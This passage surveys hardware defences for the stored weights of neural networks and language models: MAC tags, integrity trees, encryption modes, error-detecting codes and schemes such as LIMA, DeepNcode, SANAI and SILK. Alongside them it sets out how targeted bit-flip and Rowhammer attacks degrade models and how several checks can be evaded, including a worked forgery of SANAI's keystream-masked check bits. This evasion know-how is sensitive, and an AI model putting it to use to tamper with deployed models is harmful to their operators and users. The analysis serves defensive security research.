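*SoftVN* (2022), by the same researchers, applies the idea to general-purpose processors. Software supplies the version numbers for large data structures with simple access patterns, and the processor protects other data in the conventional way.

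### Results from 2026

Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison independently in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, simulating 13 networks on a server chip and a phone chip. The table shows the average slowdown.

| Protection | Server chip | Phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 64-byte units | 22.04% | 21.10% |
| Tree, 512-byte units | 8.49% | 5.84% |
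| MGX, 64-byte units | 10.93% | 10.95% |
| MGX, 512-byte units | 4.28% | 2.90% |

The figures for MGX with 512-byte units are close to the 3.2% that its designers reported. This agreement makes them more credible, although both groups used versions of the same accelerator simulator, SCALE-Sim. Larger units helped the tree much more than in the earlier study, probably because each version number also covered 512 bytes, which made the tree much smaller. Neither study included a language model of many gigabytes.

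Xuan and colleagues then tried to eliminate the remaining traffic for tags. Their accelerator XORs the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one layer tag. It can also use a single tag for all the model's weights, which stays on the chip. In their simulations, keeping layer tags in external memory increased traffic by 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the phone chip. With a single tag for the model, however, the chip can't complete the check until inference ends.

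Because XOR ignores order, an attacker could swap two blocks undetected if their tags depended only on their contents. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including the address, version number, layer number and position in the layer in each block's tag. The address alone should be enough to prevent swaps, because no two blocks share one.

The paper's encryption method is less convincing. To save hardware, the accelerator runs AES once for several 16-byte pieces of data. It then derives a separate mask for each piece by XORing the AES output with a different combination of round keys, which AES computes internally from the main key. An attacker who knows two pieces of a public model can recover both masks and XOR them, which cancels the AES output and leaves only a combination of round keys. In AES-128, a single round key is enough to work out the main key. The researchers argue that each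 mask looks random but do not address what several masks reveal together. The integrity check uses a separate key, so an attacker who recovered the encryption key could read the weights but not forge tags.

### A MAC compared with encrypted parity

The next table compares a MAC that uses 64-bit tags and an on-chip version number with Maji and colleagues' encrypted parity, which covers groups of 64 eight-bit weights. The comparison assumes the MAC is ideal.

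| | Encrypted parity | MAC with version number |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | must scramble whole blocks | any secure mode, including CTR |
| Altered data | missed with probability of at most about 2^−64 | missed with probability 2^−64 |
| Old data after an update under the same key | accepted | rejected |
| Extra memory | none | 12.5% for 64-byte units, 1.6% for 512-byte units |
| Loss of precision | one bit per weight | none |
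| Extra logic for the check | 448 XOR gates | a MAC circuit |

A MAC's biggest advantage is that it detects tampering under CTR, even if the attacker knows all the weights. Designers like CTR because the chip can compute the keystream while it waits for the memory. When the ciphertext arrives, decryption takes only an XOR. With a block cipher such as CRAFT, the chip has to wait for the data before it can start decrypting.

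Rejecting old data does not require a MAC, since a version number in CRAFT's tweak would also do it. Under CTR, a version number alone would not help, because an attacker who knew both the old and current weights could re-encrypt the old ones with the current keystream.

The storage needed for tags depends on how much data each tag covers. For an 8 GB model, 64-bit tags take up 1 GB with 64-byte units, 125 MB with 512-byte units and about 63 MB with 1 KB units. Storing the tags in the weights' lowest bits would avoid the need for this extra space. Extra reads use energy as well as time. On Xuan and colleagues' simulated server chip, MGX increased the energy for memory access by 13.8% with 64-byte units and 8.9% with 512-byte units, compared with 30.8% for a tree with 64-byte units.

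The added circuitry takes up little of a large chip but a significant share of a small one. In the 2020 paper, Hua and colleagues estimated that a GMAC circuit would add 16.3% to the lookup tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA, in the CHaiDNN accelerator. That circuit handles about 1 GB per second, while one channel of the memory they simulated delivers up to about ten times as much. Checking data at full memory speed would therefore take several such circuits. For a chip the size of Google's first TPU, the GuardNN paper estimates that enough AES circuits to match the memory would add only 0.3% to the area and 1.8% to the power. The estimate excludes a separate circuit for the tags.

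## How do attacks that flip many bits get past error-detecting codes?

An error-detecting code misses a set of bit flips only if they turn one valid codeword into another. Random faults rarely do this, but an attacker who knows the code can choose flips that do. A parity check misses any even number of flips among the bits it covers, and a code with minimum distance *d* can miss as few as *d* flips.

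### Flips that cancel

If an attacker flips the top two bits of the weight 5 (00000101), it becomes −59 (11000101), but its parity stays even.

Two random flips rarely land in the same weight. In a model with 10 million 8-bit weights, the chance is about 1 in 11 million. But an attacker who can choose the bits can flip two in each target weight, so parity only doubles the number of flips required.

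Error correction reduces the number of flips an attacker needs. If a code has minimum distance *d* and its decoder repairs up to *t* wrong bits, *d* − *t* well-chosen flips are enough, because the decoder then flips the other *t* bits itself. This is why SECDED can fail at three flips. *SANAI* tested a code with a minimum distance of 5 that corrects two bits. In about 47% of cases, three random flips in one block made the decoder write wrong weights without raising an alarm. A decoder that only detected errors would have caught every one of these cases.

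Physical attacks can easily flip an even number of bits. *Bypassing Parity Protected Cryptography Using Laser Fault Injection in Cyber-Physical System* describes a test in which a laser did this to a parity-protected circuit for the cipher PRESENT.

It is less clear how often a laser pulse flips an even number of bits. *Enhancing IoT Security for Sustainable Development* (Maatallah, Mestiri et al., 2025) reports a 99.293% probability for a single pulse, citing *Attacks in Reality* (Breier, He et al., 2017). However, its comparison table gives the same 99.293% as the 2017 study's fault coverage, which is the share of faults a check detects. Simple parity misses every fault that flips an even number of bits, so both figures cannot be true of it. The 99.293% may be the coverage of one of the stronger codes in the 2017 study, so it is not reliable evidence about parity.

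Maatallah and colleagues also simulated their own parity-based protection for PRESENT. It detected every random fault with an odd number of flipped bits but missed some with an even number. Checking the two 32-bit halves of the data separately, instead of all 64 bits together, cut the share of two-bit faults it missed from 11% to 4.7%.

Stronger codes only raise the number of flipped bits that are guaranteed to be detected. Moradi and Schellenberg explain in *Beware of Insufficient Redundancy* that a recent method for building such codes into cryptographic circuits assumes that the attacker injects at most *t* single-bit faults.

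### Choosing which bits to flip

A bit-flip attack changes a few carefully chosen bits of a model's stored weights. Much later work builds on progressive bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019. It picks one bit at a time, using the model's gradients, which show how strongly each bit affects the model's errors. ResNet-18 has about 94 million bits. Hosseini, Liu and colleagues report in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)* that flipping 13 of them reduced the model's accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection from 69.8% to 0.1%.

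Deliberately chosen bit flips do far more damage than random ones. In *SANAI*'s tests, a ResNet-18 that sorts small images into ten classes was still 87.5% accurate after roughly 90,000 random flips in its most sensitive layers. With 500 flips chosen by progressive search, its accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing.

Other attacks are designed to cause a specific error instead of a general loss of accuracy. In the same tests, 10 to 20 flips made a larger network, ResNet-50, assign about 98% of the images from one chosen class to another. Almost all of these flips were in the network's last layer. Such an attack can go unnoticed for a long time because the model still classifies other images correctly.

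Language models are just as vulnerable. *SANAI*, a University of Florida paper, re-implements two recent attacks on 8-bit models. AttentionBreaker (2024) flips sign bits to ruin the model, while SilentStriker (2025) is designed to make the model give wrong answers in fluent text. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

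| Attack | Model | Flips | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | Qwen2-0.5B | 10 | 45.6% → 25.8% | 17.65 → 1,294 |
| AttentionBreaker | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | 71.0% → 27.0% | 10.89 → 64,978 |
| AttentionBreaker | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 79.2% → 25.0% | 7.74 → 31,047 |
| SilentStriker | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 160 | 70.0% → 37.0% | 10.89 → 12.3 |
| SilentStriker | Qwen2.5-7B | 160 | 78.5% → 76.0% | 7.74 → 8.05 |

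The results vary widely between models. SilentStriker barely affected Qwen2.5-7B, and a drop of 2.5 points on only 500 test questions could be chance. But three sign flips cut the same model's MMLU score to 23.5%, while its perplexity rose only from 7.74 to 7.84. An operator who monitored only perplexity would probably not have noticed the damage.

The researchers made these flips in software and assumed that an attacker can flip any bit. Real memory limits which bits an attacker can flip. Hosseini and colleagues report that DeepHammer, which carried out the flips chosen by progressive search on an Intel processor with DDR3 memory, flipped only one bit per memory page. A page is usually 4,096 bytes, so a parity bit for each weight would have detected every flip.

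On graphics memory, GPUThor flipped up to about one in every 21,000 bits, but very few 16-byte words received more than one flip. An attacker who needs to flip ten particular sign bits has to move the model around in memory until those bits line up with weak cells. To get past SECDED too, the attacker needs at least three weak cells in the right places in each word.

### Checksums and hashes

Most defences against bit-flip attacks assume unencrypted weights. RADAR stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and checks the weights against it while the model runs. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reports that RADAR has a detection rate of 96.1% and uses 5.6 KB of memory for ResNet-18. That memory use implies groups of about 500 weights. The paper also points out that an attacker can defeat RADAR by flipping one more bit, in the checksum itself.

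Keeping the checksums on the chip would prevent that. For a model of eight billion weights, they would take up about 4 MB. But because a 2-bit checksum has only four possible values, many changes to a group of weights leave its checksum unchanged.

Hosseini and colleagues' own defence, LIMA, needs no stored checksum. The owner adjusts some weights by one step so that the top two bits of each group's sum match the bottom two. For example, the weights −8, 7, 14 and 8 sum to 21 (00010101), whose top two bits are 00 and bottom two are 01. Lowering the 7 to 6 makes the sum 20 (00010100), and the two pairs match. The researchers protected the top bits because more than 95% of the flips selected by progressive search were in the top two bits of a weight.

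LIMA detected every attack it was tested against, but flips in two weights can cancel out in the sum it checks. If an attacker flips the sign bit of a weight of 14, the weight becomes −114 and the sum falls by 128. If the attacker also flips the sign bit of a weight of −8, that weight becomes 120 and the sum returns to its original value, so the check passes.

Hosseini and colleagues try to prevent such evasion by keeping secret how the weights are grouped. Their scheme lets a group have any starting point and any fixed spacing between its members. A layer with two million weights and groups of 512 then has about a billion possible groupings. That is too few to keep the grouping secret from the attacker they assume, who knows all the weights. The attacker can test each grouping on a copy of the model, and most wrong ones fail after one or two sums, so an ordinary computer could search them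 all.

HASHTAG compares hashes of selected layers with hashes taken before the model was deployed. Velčický and colleagues report that HASHTAG detected all attacks on ResNet-18 with 1.8 KB of extra memory and 0.01% more computation. An attacker's obvious response is to target a layer that has no hash.

*SANAI*'s experiments show that a defence covering only some layers can miss the ones under attack. AttentionBreaker's ten flips in Llama-3-8B-Instruct all hit one layer. Protecting the most sensitive 10% or 20% of the model left this layer out, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 27.0%. Protecting 30% included the layer and restored accuracy to 71.0%. On Qwen2-0.5B, selecting layers by the size of their weights failed because it missed the small attention layers that the attack targets.

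### Longer codewords

Velčický and colleagues' DeepNcode replaces each weight with a longer codeword, so an attacker has to flip more bits to turn one weight into another. Changing 5 (0101) to −3 (1101) takes one flip in ordinary 4-bit storage but seven in their 7-bit example.

On three image classifiers, DeepNcode increased the average number of flips needed for a successful attack by 6.6 to 7.6 times for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 times for 8-bit weights. It doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it needs 50% to 125% more memory.

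The designers give the weight values that known attacks most often swap codes that differ in many bits. They can't do this for every pair, because sixteen values stored in seven bits cannot all be more than three flips apart. An attacker who knows the code can therefore look for a harmful change that takes only three flips. The decoding program also has to be intact. Velčický and colleagues assume that it is stored in flash memory, where Rowhammer can't alter it.

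### Keyed interleaving

*SANAI* describes a defence that can detect and correct flips. It protects the most sensitive layers with BCH codes and hides the check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra memory. By default, it puts five check bits in an 8-bit weight, which leaves three bits of the original value. The preprint reports practically no loss of accuracy, but it also states that these weights move by at most one low-bit step, which is impossible with five hidden bits.

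In the lighter version of the scheme, each codeword covers the top four bits of 24 weights and can correct four flips. If the 24 weights are neighbours, an attacker who knows the layout can overload a codeword with five flips. Keyed interleaving uses a secret key to shuffle each layer's weights among the codewords, so the attacker can't tell which weights share a codeword. With 1,000 codewords, an attacker flipping bits blindly needs about 680 flips for an even chance of hitting at least one codeword five times.

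When each codeword covered neighbouring weights, 22 codewords received more than four of the 500 flips that ruined the ten-class ResNet-18, and one received 14. Accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With keyed interleaving, no codeword received more than three of the same flips, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

They repeated this with other combinations of two networks and three image collections. Interleaving restored accuracy in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where accuracy reached only 1.5% because the code covered 10% of the weights and the attack also damaged the rest. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet list five codewords with more than four flips but give the maximum per codeword as two, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

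Small layers benefit less because the key shuffles weights only within a layer. The first layer of the ten-class ResNet-18 has 1,728 weights, which make 72 codewords. A hundred blind flips in this layer would overload about one codeword on average.

#### Attackers who know the code

For language models, the researchers used a stronger code, in which each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights and up to 12 flips can be corrected. Each codeword contains only 12 sign bits, so the decoder can always repair an attack that flips only sign bits. The researchers confirmed this with an adaptive attacker, who chose sign bits by their effect after correction. On Qwen2-0.5B, this attacker flipped 16,056 sign bits without changing the corrected model.

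This guarantee depends on the check bits being intact. If an attacker flips all 12 sign bits in a codeword, a single wrong check bit brings the total to 13 errors, one more than the code can correct. The main experiments assume that faults do not reach the layers that hold the check bits.

A code-aware attacker can also reach 13 by flipping a second bit in one of the weights. Without interleaving, this attacker needed about 600 errors to damage Qwen2-0.5B, 23 times as many as the 26 flips that do the same damage to the unprotected model. With interleaving, 1,300 errors had no effect if the attacker lacked the key. An attacker with the key could overload codewords again, but 650 errors raised perplexity only to 1,170, compared with 37,635 without interleaving.

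The factor of 23 measures the effort needed to do damage, whether or not the attack is detected. The decoder flagged the attacks that did damage but could not repair them. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to turn one codeword into another, which takes at least 25 bit flips with this code, usually including hidden check bits. The factor also comes from a single small model. On Llama-3.2-1B, 1,300 code-aware errors raised perplexity only from 14.2 to 23.

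### Check bits under a secret keystream

The researchers also designed two small circuits that check weights as the accelerator reads them. The main one, Design A, treats 16 consecutive 8-bit weights as a block. It computes 14 check bits from the upper seven bits of all 16 weights, using a code with a minimum distance of 5. The owner XORs the check bits with a keystream generated from a secret seed, then stores them in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. *SANAI* claims that an attacker cannot forge the check bits without this seed.

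That claim is wrong, for the same reason that linear codes fail under CTR. Let *m* be the upper bits of the weights, *p*(*m*) their check bits and *z* the keystream. The memory then holds *m* and *s* = *p*(*m*) ⊕ *z*. An attacker picks any change *e*, computes *p*(*e*) by the code's public rule, and XORs *e* into *m* and *p*(*e*) into *s*. When the chip removes the keystream, it gets

*s* ⊕ *p*(*e*) ⊕ *z* = *p*(*m*) ⊕ *p*(*e*) = *p*(*m* ⊕ *e*),

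which are the correct check bits for the altered weights. The attacker needs neither the seed nor the original weights.

Design A does not use keyed interleaving, which might have helped by hiding which weights share a block. Its circuit receives one weight at a time and forms blocks from consecutive addresses. An attacker who can write to the memory can therefore flip the sign bits of all 16 weights in a block, along with the matching check bits, by changing at most 30 bits. A Rowhammer attacker needs at least five flips in one block. By a standard estimate, about 15,000 of the 244 million possible combinations of five flips would pass the check.

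If the attacker can also read the memory, they can recover the keystream *z* by XORing *s* with *p*(*m*). The generator has only a 20-bit state, and two blocks reveal 28 bits of its output.

Design A still works against natural faults and against attackers who don't take the code into account. It detected all 70,192 single flips in the researchers' tests and adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area. However, it only raises an alarm, and the accelerator keeps computing with the altered weights unless software stops it.

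The other circuit, Design B, misses sign-bit flips, the ones attackers most often want. It multiplies the 16 weights in a block by secret factors of +1 or −1, adds them up, divides the total by 64 and rounds the result. One hidden bit records whether the rounded result is odd or even. Flipping the bit worth 64 in any weight moves the result by one, which changes the hidden bit, and the circuit detected all such flips. Flipping a sign bit changes the weight by 128 and moves the result by two, so the hidden bit stays the same, and Design B detected none of these flips. AttentionBreaker flips only sign bits, so the circuit would miss the whole attack. The researchers chose Design A as their main design for this reason.

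### What encryption changes

Under a block cipher such as AES in XTS mode, flipping one bit in a 16-byte block randomises all the weights in that block, and flipping more bits in the same block does no further damage. The table compares this with the effect of the same flips on unencrypted weights. It assumes that each byte holds seven bits of a weight and one parity bit, and that the owner encrypts them together.

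| Flips | Unencrypted, or encrypted with CTR | Encrypted with AES in XTS mode |
|---|---|---|
| One | always detected | missed 1 time in 65,536 |
| Two in the same weight | always missed | missed 1 time in 65,536 |
| 13, each in a different block | always detected | missed with probability 2^−208 |
| 26, two in each of 13 weights in different blocks | always missed | missed with probability 2^−208 |

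An attacker can hide a change to an unencrypted codeword from an error-detecting code by flipping more bits in that codeword, but this strategy doesn't work when a block cipher encrypts the codeword.

The same check bits would also be much more effective if the owner encrypted whole blocks of weights with AES instead of XORing the check bits with a keystream. Design A's 16 weights fill exactly one AES block. An altered block would pass only once in 16,384 times, and the attacker could no longer calculate a change that passes. Codewords like DeepNcode's would gain even more. If each 8-bit weight took up 12 bits, an AES block would hold ten weights and 40 bits of redundancy, and an altered block would pass with a probability of about 2^−40.

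A Rowhammer attacker can produce only a few altered versions of each block because the positions of its weak cells are fixed. A block with three weak cells has seven altered versions, and the chance that any of them passes 16 parity tests is about 7 in 65,536. An attacker with write access is not limited to flipping weak cells and can try many more versions.

If a change goes undetected, the random weights would spoil an attack such as SilentStriker, which depends on precise changes. But an attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need precision.

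In CTR mode, flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the decrypted plaintext, so the ten bit flips that ruined Llama-3-8B-Instruct would do the same damage if an attacker made them in the ciphertext. The attacker has to know which weights to target, and this is easy to find out for a public model. It is harder if the weights are secret, although a model fine-tuned from a public one probably has its sensitive weights in many of the same places.

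CTR encryption makes Rowhammer less reliable. Each weak cell can flip in only one direction, so whether it flips depends on the value it holds. If the weights are public and unencrypted, an attacker knows these values and can choose cells that will flip. Encrypted bits look random, so an attacker who cannot read the ciphertext has only a 50% chance of flipping each chosen bit.

A weak memory cell flips only if it holds the right value, which matters most for attacks that need several flips at once. Suppose an attacker tries to get past a code with a minimum distance of 5 by flipping five particular bits, and each cell has a 1/2 chance of holding the right value. All five bits flip with probability 1/32, and none flip with the same probability. In the other 94% of cases, one to four bits flip and the code detects the attack. An attacker who can read the ciphertext can avoid this by choosing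 cells that hold the right values, and one who can write to the memory doesn't need weak cells.

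## How can a very large model be checked before its weights are used?

A chip can check a very large model by dividing it into verification units, each with its own integrity tag, and testing every unit as it arrives from memory. Larger units reduce the number of tags, which take up memory and slow down reading, but the chip then has to buffer more data, or compute with more unchecked data, before each test is complete.

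The weights of a language model with 70 billion 4-bit weights occupy 35 GB. When the model generates text for one user (a batch size of one), the chip reads almost all of them for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the memory delivers 100 GB per second, reading them takes 0.35 seconds, so the chip can generate at most 2.9 tokens per second.

### Small units, large units and a single tag

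The table compares three unit sizes for this model. The last two columns apply if the chip checks each unit before computing with it, and the wait includes only the time to transfer the data.

| Check | Storage for tags | Extra reading per token | Data buffered before use | Wait before computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 4.4 GB | 12.5% | 64 bytes | under 1 nanosecond |
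| 16-byte tag per 8 KiB | 68 MB | 0.2% | 8 KiB | 82 nanoseconds |
| One 16-byte tag for the model | 16 bytes | practically none | 35 GB | 0.35 seconds |

With 64-byte units, the chip reads 39.4 GB per token, and its speed falls from 2.9 to 2.5 tokens per second. These figures assume that the chip fetches eight neighbouring tags at once and keeps them until it has used them all. Fetching every tag separately is much slower. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) simulated GuardNN with 64-byte units and no tag cache, and found it 44% slower than an unprotected accelerator.

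With 8 KiB units, the tags add less than a millisecond to each token. A second buffer lets the chip compute with one unit while the next arrives, so it doesn't have to wait 82 nanoseconds for every unit. If the model has 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, and the chip waits once at the start of every matrix, the waits add 46 microseconds, or 0.01%, to the time per token. The two buffers use 16 KiB, but a chip that reads many data streams in parallel needs a pair for each stream.

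If a single tag covers the whole model, the chip can't check the weights before computing with them, because no chip can buffer 35 GB. Reading the weights once to check them and again to use them would let an attacker change them in between. The chip can instead compute first and withhold the output token until it has verified the tag. This adds little delay, because the token isn't ready until the chip has read the last weights anyway.

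Until the check finishes, the chip must either withhold its intermediate results or be able to discard them, including new entries in the KV cache (the stored results from earlier tokens that a language model reuses). If the check fails, the chip has wasted 0.35 seconds, and the failure doesn't show which part of the 35 GB is wrong.

### Checking only some of the units

A chip can save work by checking a random fraction *f* of the units on each pass through the model. If *m* units have been altered and stay that way, the probability of detecting the change within *k* passes is

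1 − (1 − *f*)^(*mk*)

This ignores the tiny chance that an altered unit passes its check.

| Units checked per pass | One altered unit, detected in one pass | Ten altered units, detected in one pass | Passes for 95% detection of one altered unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

In the 70-billion-weight example, 299 passes take 105 seconds. By then the model may have finished a whole answer with altered weights. An attacker who alters one unit for a single pass and then restores it escapes detection by a 1% check 99 times out of 100. The chip also has to keep its selection secret, because an attacker who knew which units would be checked could alter only the others.

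Partial checking saves little memory traffic if the units are large, since checking every 8 KiB unit adds only 0.2%. It mainly reduces the work of the MAC circuit. With 64-byte units, checking a tenth of the model cuts the extra traffic from 12.5% to about 1.25%, but the tags still occupy 4.4 GB. Partial checks are useful for finding lasting memory faults in the background, but they can't ensure that the chip uses only correct weights.

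### Fitting units to the order of reading

An accelerator reads data in pieces called tiles. If a tile covers only part of a verification unit, the accelerator still has to read the whole unit to check its tag. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for the best compromise between these redundant reads and the reads of the tags.

The shape of the unit that each tag covers can matter as much as its size. In one example, a layer writes a tile of 30 by 30 numbers, and the next layer needs only 20 of the 30 columns. With one tag for the whole tile, the accelerator must also read the 300 numbers in the other columns. Units of ten numbers along each row avoid this but require 60 tags. Units of 300 numbers, each spanning ten full columns, cover the 600 needed numbers exactly with two tags.

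SecureLoop works in three steps:

1. It finds efficient tile sizes and reading orders for each layer. It treats the slower of the memory and the cryptographic circuit as the limit on how fast data can arrive.
2. It tries different sizes and directions for the units. Instead of simulating every read, it uses modular arithmetic to count how many units cross the edge of a tile.
3. It adjusts neighbouring layers together, because the best choice for one layer can cause redundant reads in the next.

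Compared with one tag per tile, SecureLoop reduced the extra memory traffic by 37% to 94% and made three image classifiers 3% to 33% faster. But even with its best schedule, MobileNetV2 still ran 9.9 times slower than without protection, mainly because a small cryptographic circuit needed 11 clock cycles for every 16 bytes, while the memory could deliver 64 bytes per cycle.

A larger unit doesn't solve this problem, because the chip has to authenticate the same amount of data. The fastest circuit that Lee and colleagues considered encrypts and authenticates 16 bytes per cycle and uses about 139,000 logic gates. A chip running the 70-billion-weight model would need seven of these circuits at 1 GHz to keep up with memory that delivers 100 GB per second.

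SecureLoop's search matters most for convolutional networks, whose layers often write and read the same data in different tiles. A language model's weights are simpler to lay out because they don't change during use. The owner can store each matrix in the order the chip reads it, with every 8 KiB unit inside a single tile. This becomes harder if the chip uses one tile shape to process the user's prompt and another to generate the answer.

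One solution is to choose units that fit both tile shapes. *S2Loop* points out that SecureLoop flattens each tile into a line before dividing it, so it misses some useful unit shapes. In the paper's example, one layer writes a 12 by 12 array of numbers in 4 by 4 tiles, and the next layer reads it in 6 by 6 tiles. SecureLoop's 2 by 4 units cause 48 redundant reads and 24 tag reads, while 2 by 2 units need 36 tag reads and cause no redundant reads.

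The smaller units have the lower figure in this comparison, 36 against 72, only because a tag in the example is no larger than one number. A 64-bit tag is as large as eight 8-bit numbers. With tags of that size, the figures would be 288 for the smaller units and 240 for SecureLoop's, so SecureLoop's choice would be better.

Xuan and colleagues similarly avoid redundant reads by basing the unit size on the greatest common divisor of the tile lengths and their overlap. This works well for widths of 4 and 6, but for widths of 7 and 10 the greatest common divisor is 1, so every number along that row would need its own tag.

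### Merging many tags into one

A chip can avoid reading any tags by computing one for every small block and combining them on the chip. Seculator, by Shrivastava and Sarangi, uses this approach, and its published version is called Securator. For each 64-byte block, the chip uses the hash function SHA-256 to compute a 256-bit tag from a secret device number, the layer, the feature map (one channel of the layer's data), the version number, and the block's position and contents. The chip XORs all the tags in a layer into one running total.

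The chip checks features by computing one total as it writes them and another as it reads them back, and the two totals must match. The next layer can read the blocks in any order but must read each one at least once. In simulations of five image classifiers, Shrivastava and Sarangi found their design about 16% faster than TNPU, the best of the older designs they tested.

The chip doesn't write weights during inference, so it has to check them slightly differently, by comparing the XOR of their blocks' tags with a reference value computed when it loaded the model. If it reads a block twice, it must count the tag only once, because two equal tags cancel under XOR even if the block has been altered.

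If the 70-billion-weight model has 80 equal layers, the reference values take up 2.5 KB and fit on the chip. Each value covers 437 MB, so the chip computes with a layer for 4.4 milliseconds before it finishes checking the weights. The chip must also read the whole layer to check it, so a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, would need a separate reference value for each group of weights that it can skip.

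*SeDA* combines this idea with SecureLoop. It uses SecureLoop's search to find a block size that avoids redundant reads, then merges the block tags so that the chip can use small blocks without fetching a separate tag for each. The verification result still comes only at the end of the layer.

#### Why each tag must include the block's position

Merged tags don't detect reordering if each tag depends only on its own block's ciphertext. Suppose three blocks have the 4-bit tags 1010, 0110 and 0011, which XOR to 1111. If an attacker swaps the first two blocks, the chip computes the same three tags in a different order and again gets 1111. In the model with 4-bit weights, swapping two 64-byte blocks affects 256 weights.

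If each tag also depends on the block's position, the two moved blocks get new tags, such as 1101 and 0100. The total becomes 1010, and the check fails. Securator and *SeDA* both include the position, so this attack doesn't work against them.

### Hiding checks in 4-bit weights

SILK, which Qi and colleagues at Brown University presented in an August 2026 preprint, combines the early checks of small units with the low storage of large ones. It hides a 36-bit check in every 256-byte unit and stores a 16-byte tag for every segment of 32 units, or 8 KiB. The 70-billion-weight model would need 68 MB of tags and 137 million hidden checks, which take up no extra memory.

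A 256-byte unit holds 512 weights, and SILK may change the lowest bit of any of them. Putting the check bits in 36 fixed positions would change about 18 weights in every unit, regardless of how important they are. SILK chooses which bits to change by requiring the 512 lowest bits, *z*, to satisfy 36 parity equations:

*Hz* = *c*

Here *c* is the 36-bit check, and *H* is a secret table of zeros and ones that determines which bits each equation covers. All sums are XORs.

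Suppose the four lowest bits are 1001 and there are two equations. The first covers bits 1, 3 and 4, and the second covers bits 2 and 3. Both give 0, but the required check is 10, so the first must give 1. Flipping bit 1 fixes this, and so does flipping bit 4, or bits 2 and 3 together. The owner can choose whichever change harms the model least. With 512 bits and 36 equations, there are about 2^476 solutions.

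SILK makes this choice during quantization. It builds on GPTQ, a method that rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. For a possible set of changes Δ*w*, SILK estimates the harm as

*L* = Δ*w*ᵀ*M*Δ*w* + 2*γ*ᵀΔ*w*

The matrix *M* describes how much the changes disturb the layer's output after later weights have compensated for them. The vector *γ* accounts for errors made in earlier columns. SILK finds a solution among the 96 bits in the unit whose changes disturb the output least, then tries up to 40 improvements that keep the equations satisfied.

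On the small language model TinyLlama, fixed positions increased perplexity by an average of 29.5%. Choosing the bits reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%. For all the models with symmetric 4-bit weights that Qi and colleagues tested, which had up to 14 billion weights, the increase averaged less than 0.4% and stayed below 1% for every key. Average accuracy on six other tests changed by at most 1.4 points.

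Embedding the checks takes about twice as long as ordinary GPTQ, and the owner has to repeat it for each key. A manufacturer that gives every device its own key would therefore have to quantize the model separately for each device.

#### Delayed absorption

A check should cover all the data, but hiding it there changes the data and makes the check wrong. Leaving the lowest bits out of the calculation would avoid this, but an attacker could then change those bits more easily.

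SILK solves the problem by including each unit's lowest bits one unit late, a technique called delayed absorption. SILK uses the scrambling function of Ascon, a family of lightweight ciphers that NIST standardised in 2025. The chip keeps a secret 320-bit state, whose starting value depends on the key and the segment's place in the model. It absorbs data by XORing them into the state and scrambling the result.

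For each unit, the owner's software takes three steps:

1. It absorbs the upper bits of the unit's weights and the lowest bits of the previous unit.
2. It extracts a 36-bit check from the state.
3. It chooses this unit's lowest bits so that they satisfy the parity equations for that check.

After the last unit, it absorbs the remaining lowest bits and the number of units, then computes the segment's 128-bit tag. The chip repeats the first two steps as the data arrive and checks whether the equations hold. This takes only one pass, and every stored bit affects the final tag.

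If an attacker changes an upper bit in unit 7, the state changes immediately, and the unit passes its own check with probability about 2^−36. If the attacker changes only the lowest bits, the expected check for unit 7 stays the same, and a lucky or well-informed choice may still satisfy the equations. But the chip absorbs those bits before it computes the check for unit 8, so unit 8 will almost certainly fail.

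### Release, confirm and commit

Since a unit's own check is the weaker one, SILK controls the use of each unit in three stages, called gates. *N* sets how many further units must pass before the chip may compute with a unit.

| Gate | Condition | What the chip may then do | Probability of accepting altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | the unit passes its own check | keep the unit in a buffer | up to about 2^−27 per attempt |
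| Confirm | the next *N* units also pass | compute with the unit | 2^−30 for *N* = 1, 2^−61 for *N* = 2, about 2^−122 for *N* = 4 |
| Commit | the segment's tag is correct | send results off the chip | about 2^−122 |

The release figure is higher than 2^−36 because choosing bits that are easy to compute reveals something about the secret equations. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who exploited this gained up to nine bits. The other figures allow for 64 failed attempts, after which the chip locks the key. For example, the probability for *N* = 1 is about 65/2^36. The last few units of a segment have too few units after them, so they wait for the tag.

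With *N* = 1, an attacker has about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting any altered unit into the computation before the key locks. Even then, the result has to pass the commit gate before it can leave the chip. If the segment's tag is wrong, the chip discards everything it computed from that segment.

A lasting memory fault that ECC can't correct would use up one of the 64 attempts with every token. In the 70-billion-weight example, the chip would lock the key after about 22 seconds unless the device repaired the weights or stopped first.

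### SILK compared with ordinary tags

Qi and colleagues simulated the checking circuit, which they call the guard, as it read all the weights of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B at 4 bytes per clock cycle. They compared it with several MAC designs. The Dual MAC designs store a 32-bit tag for each unit and a 128-bit tag for every 32 units, while the single MAC designs store only a 64-bit tag for each unit. The number in each design's name is its unit size in bytes.

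| Design | Extra data read | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| SILK, *N* = 1 or 2 | 0.2% | 0.41% |
| Dual MAC-256 | 1.76% | 1.95% |
| Dual MAC-512 | 0.88% | 1.19% |
| MAC-256 | 3.1% | 3.29% |
| MAC-512 | 1.6% | 1.76% |
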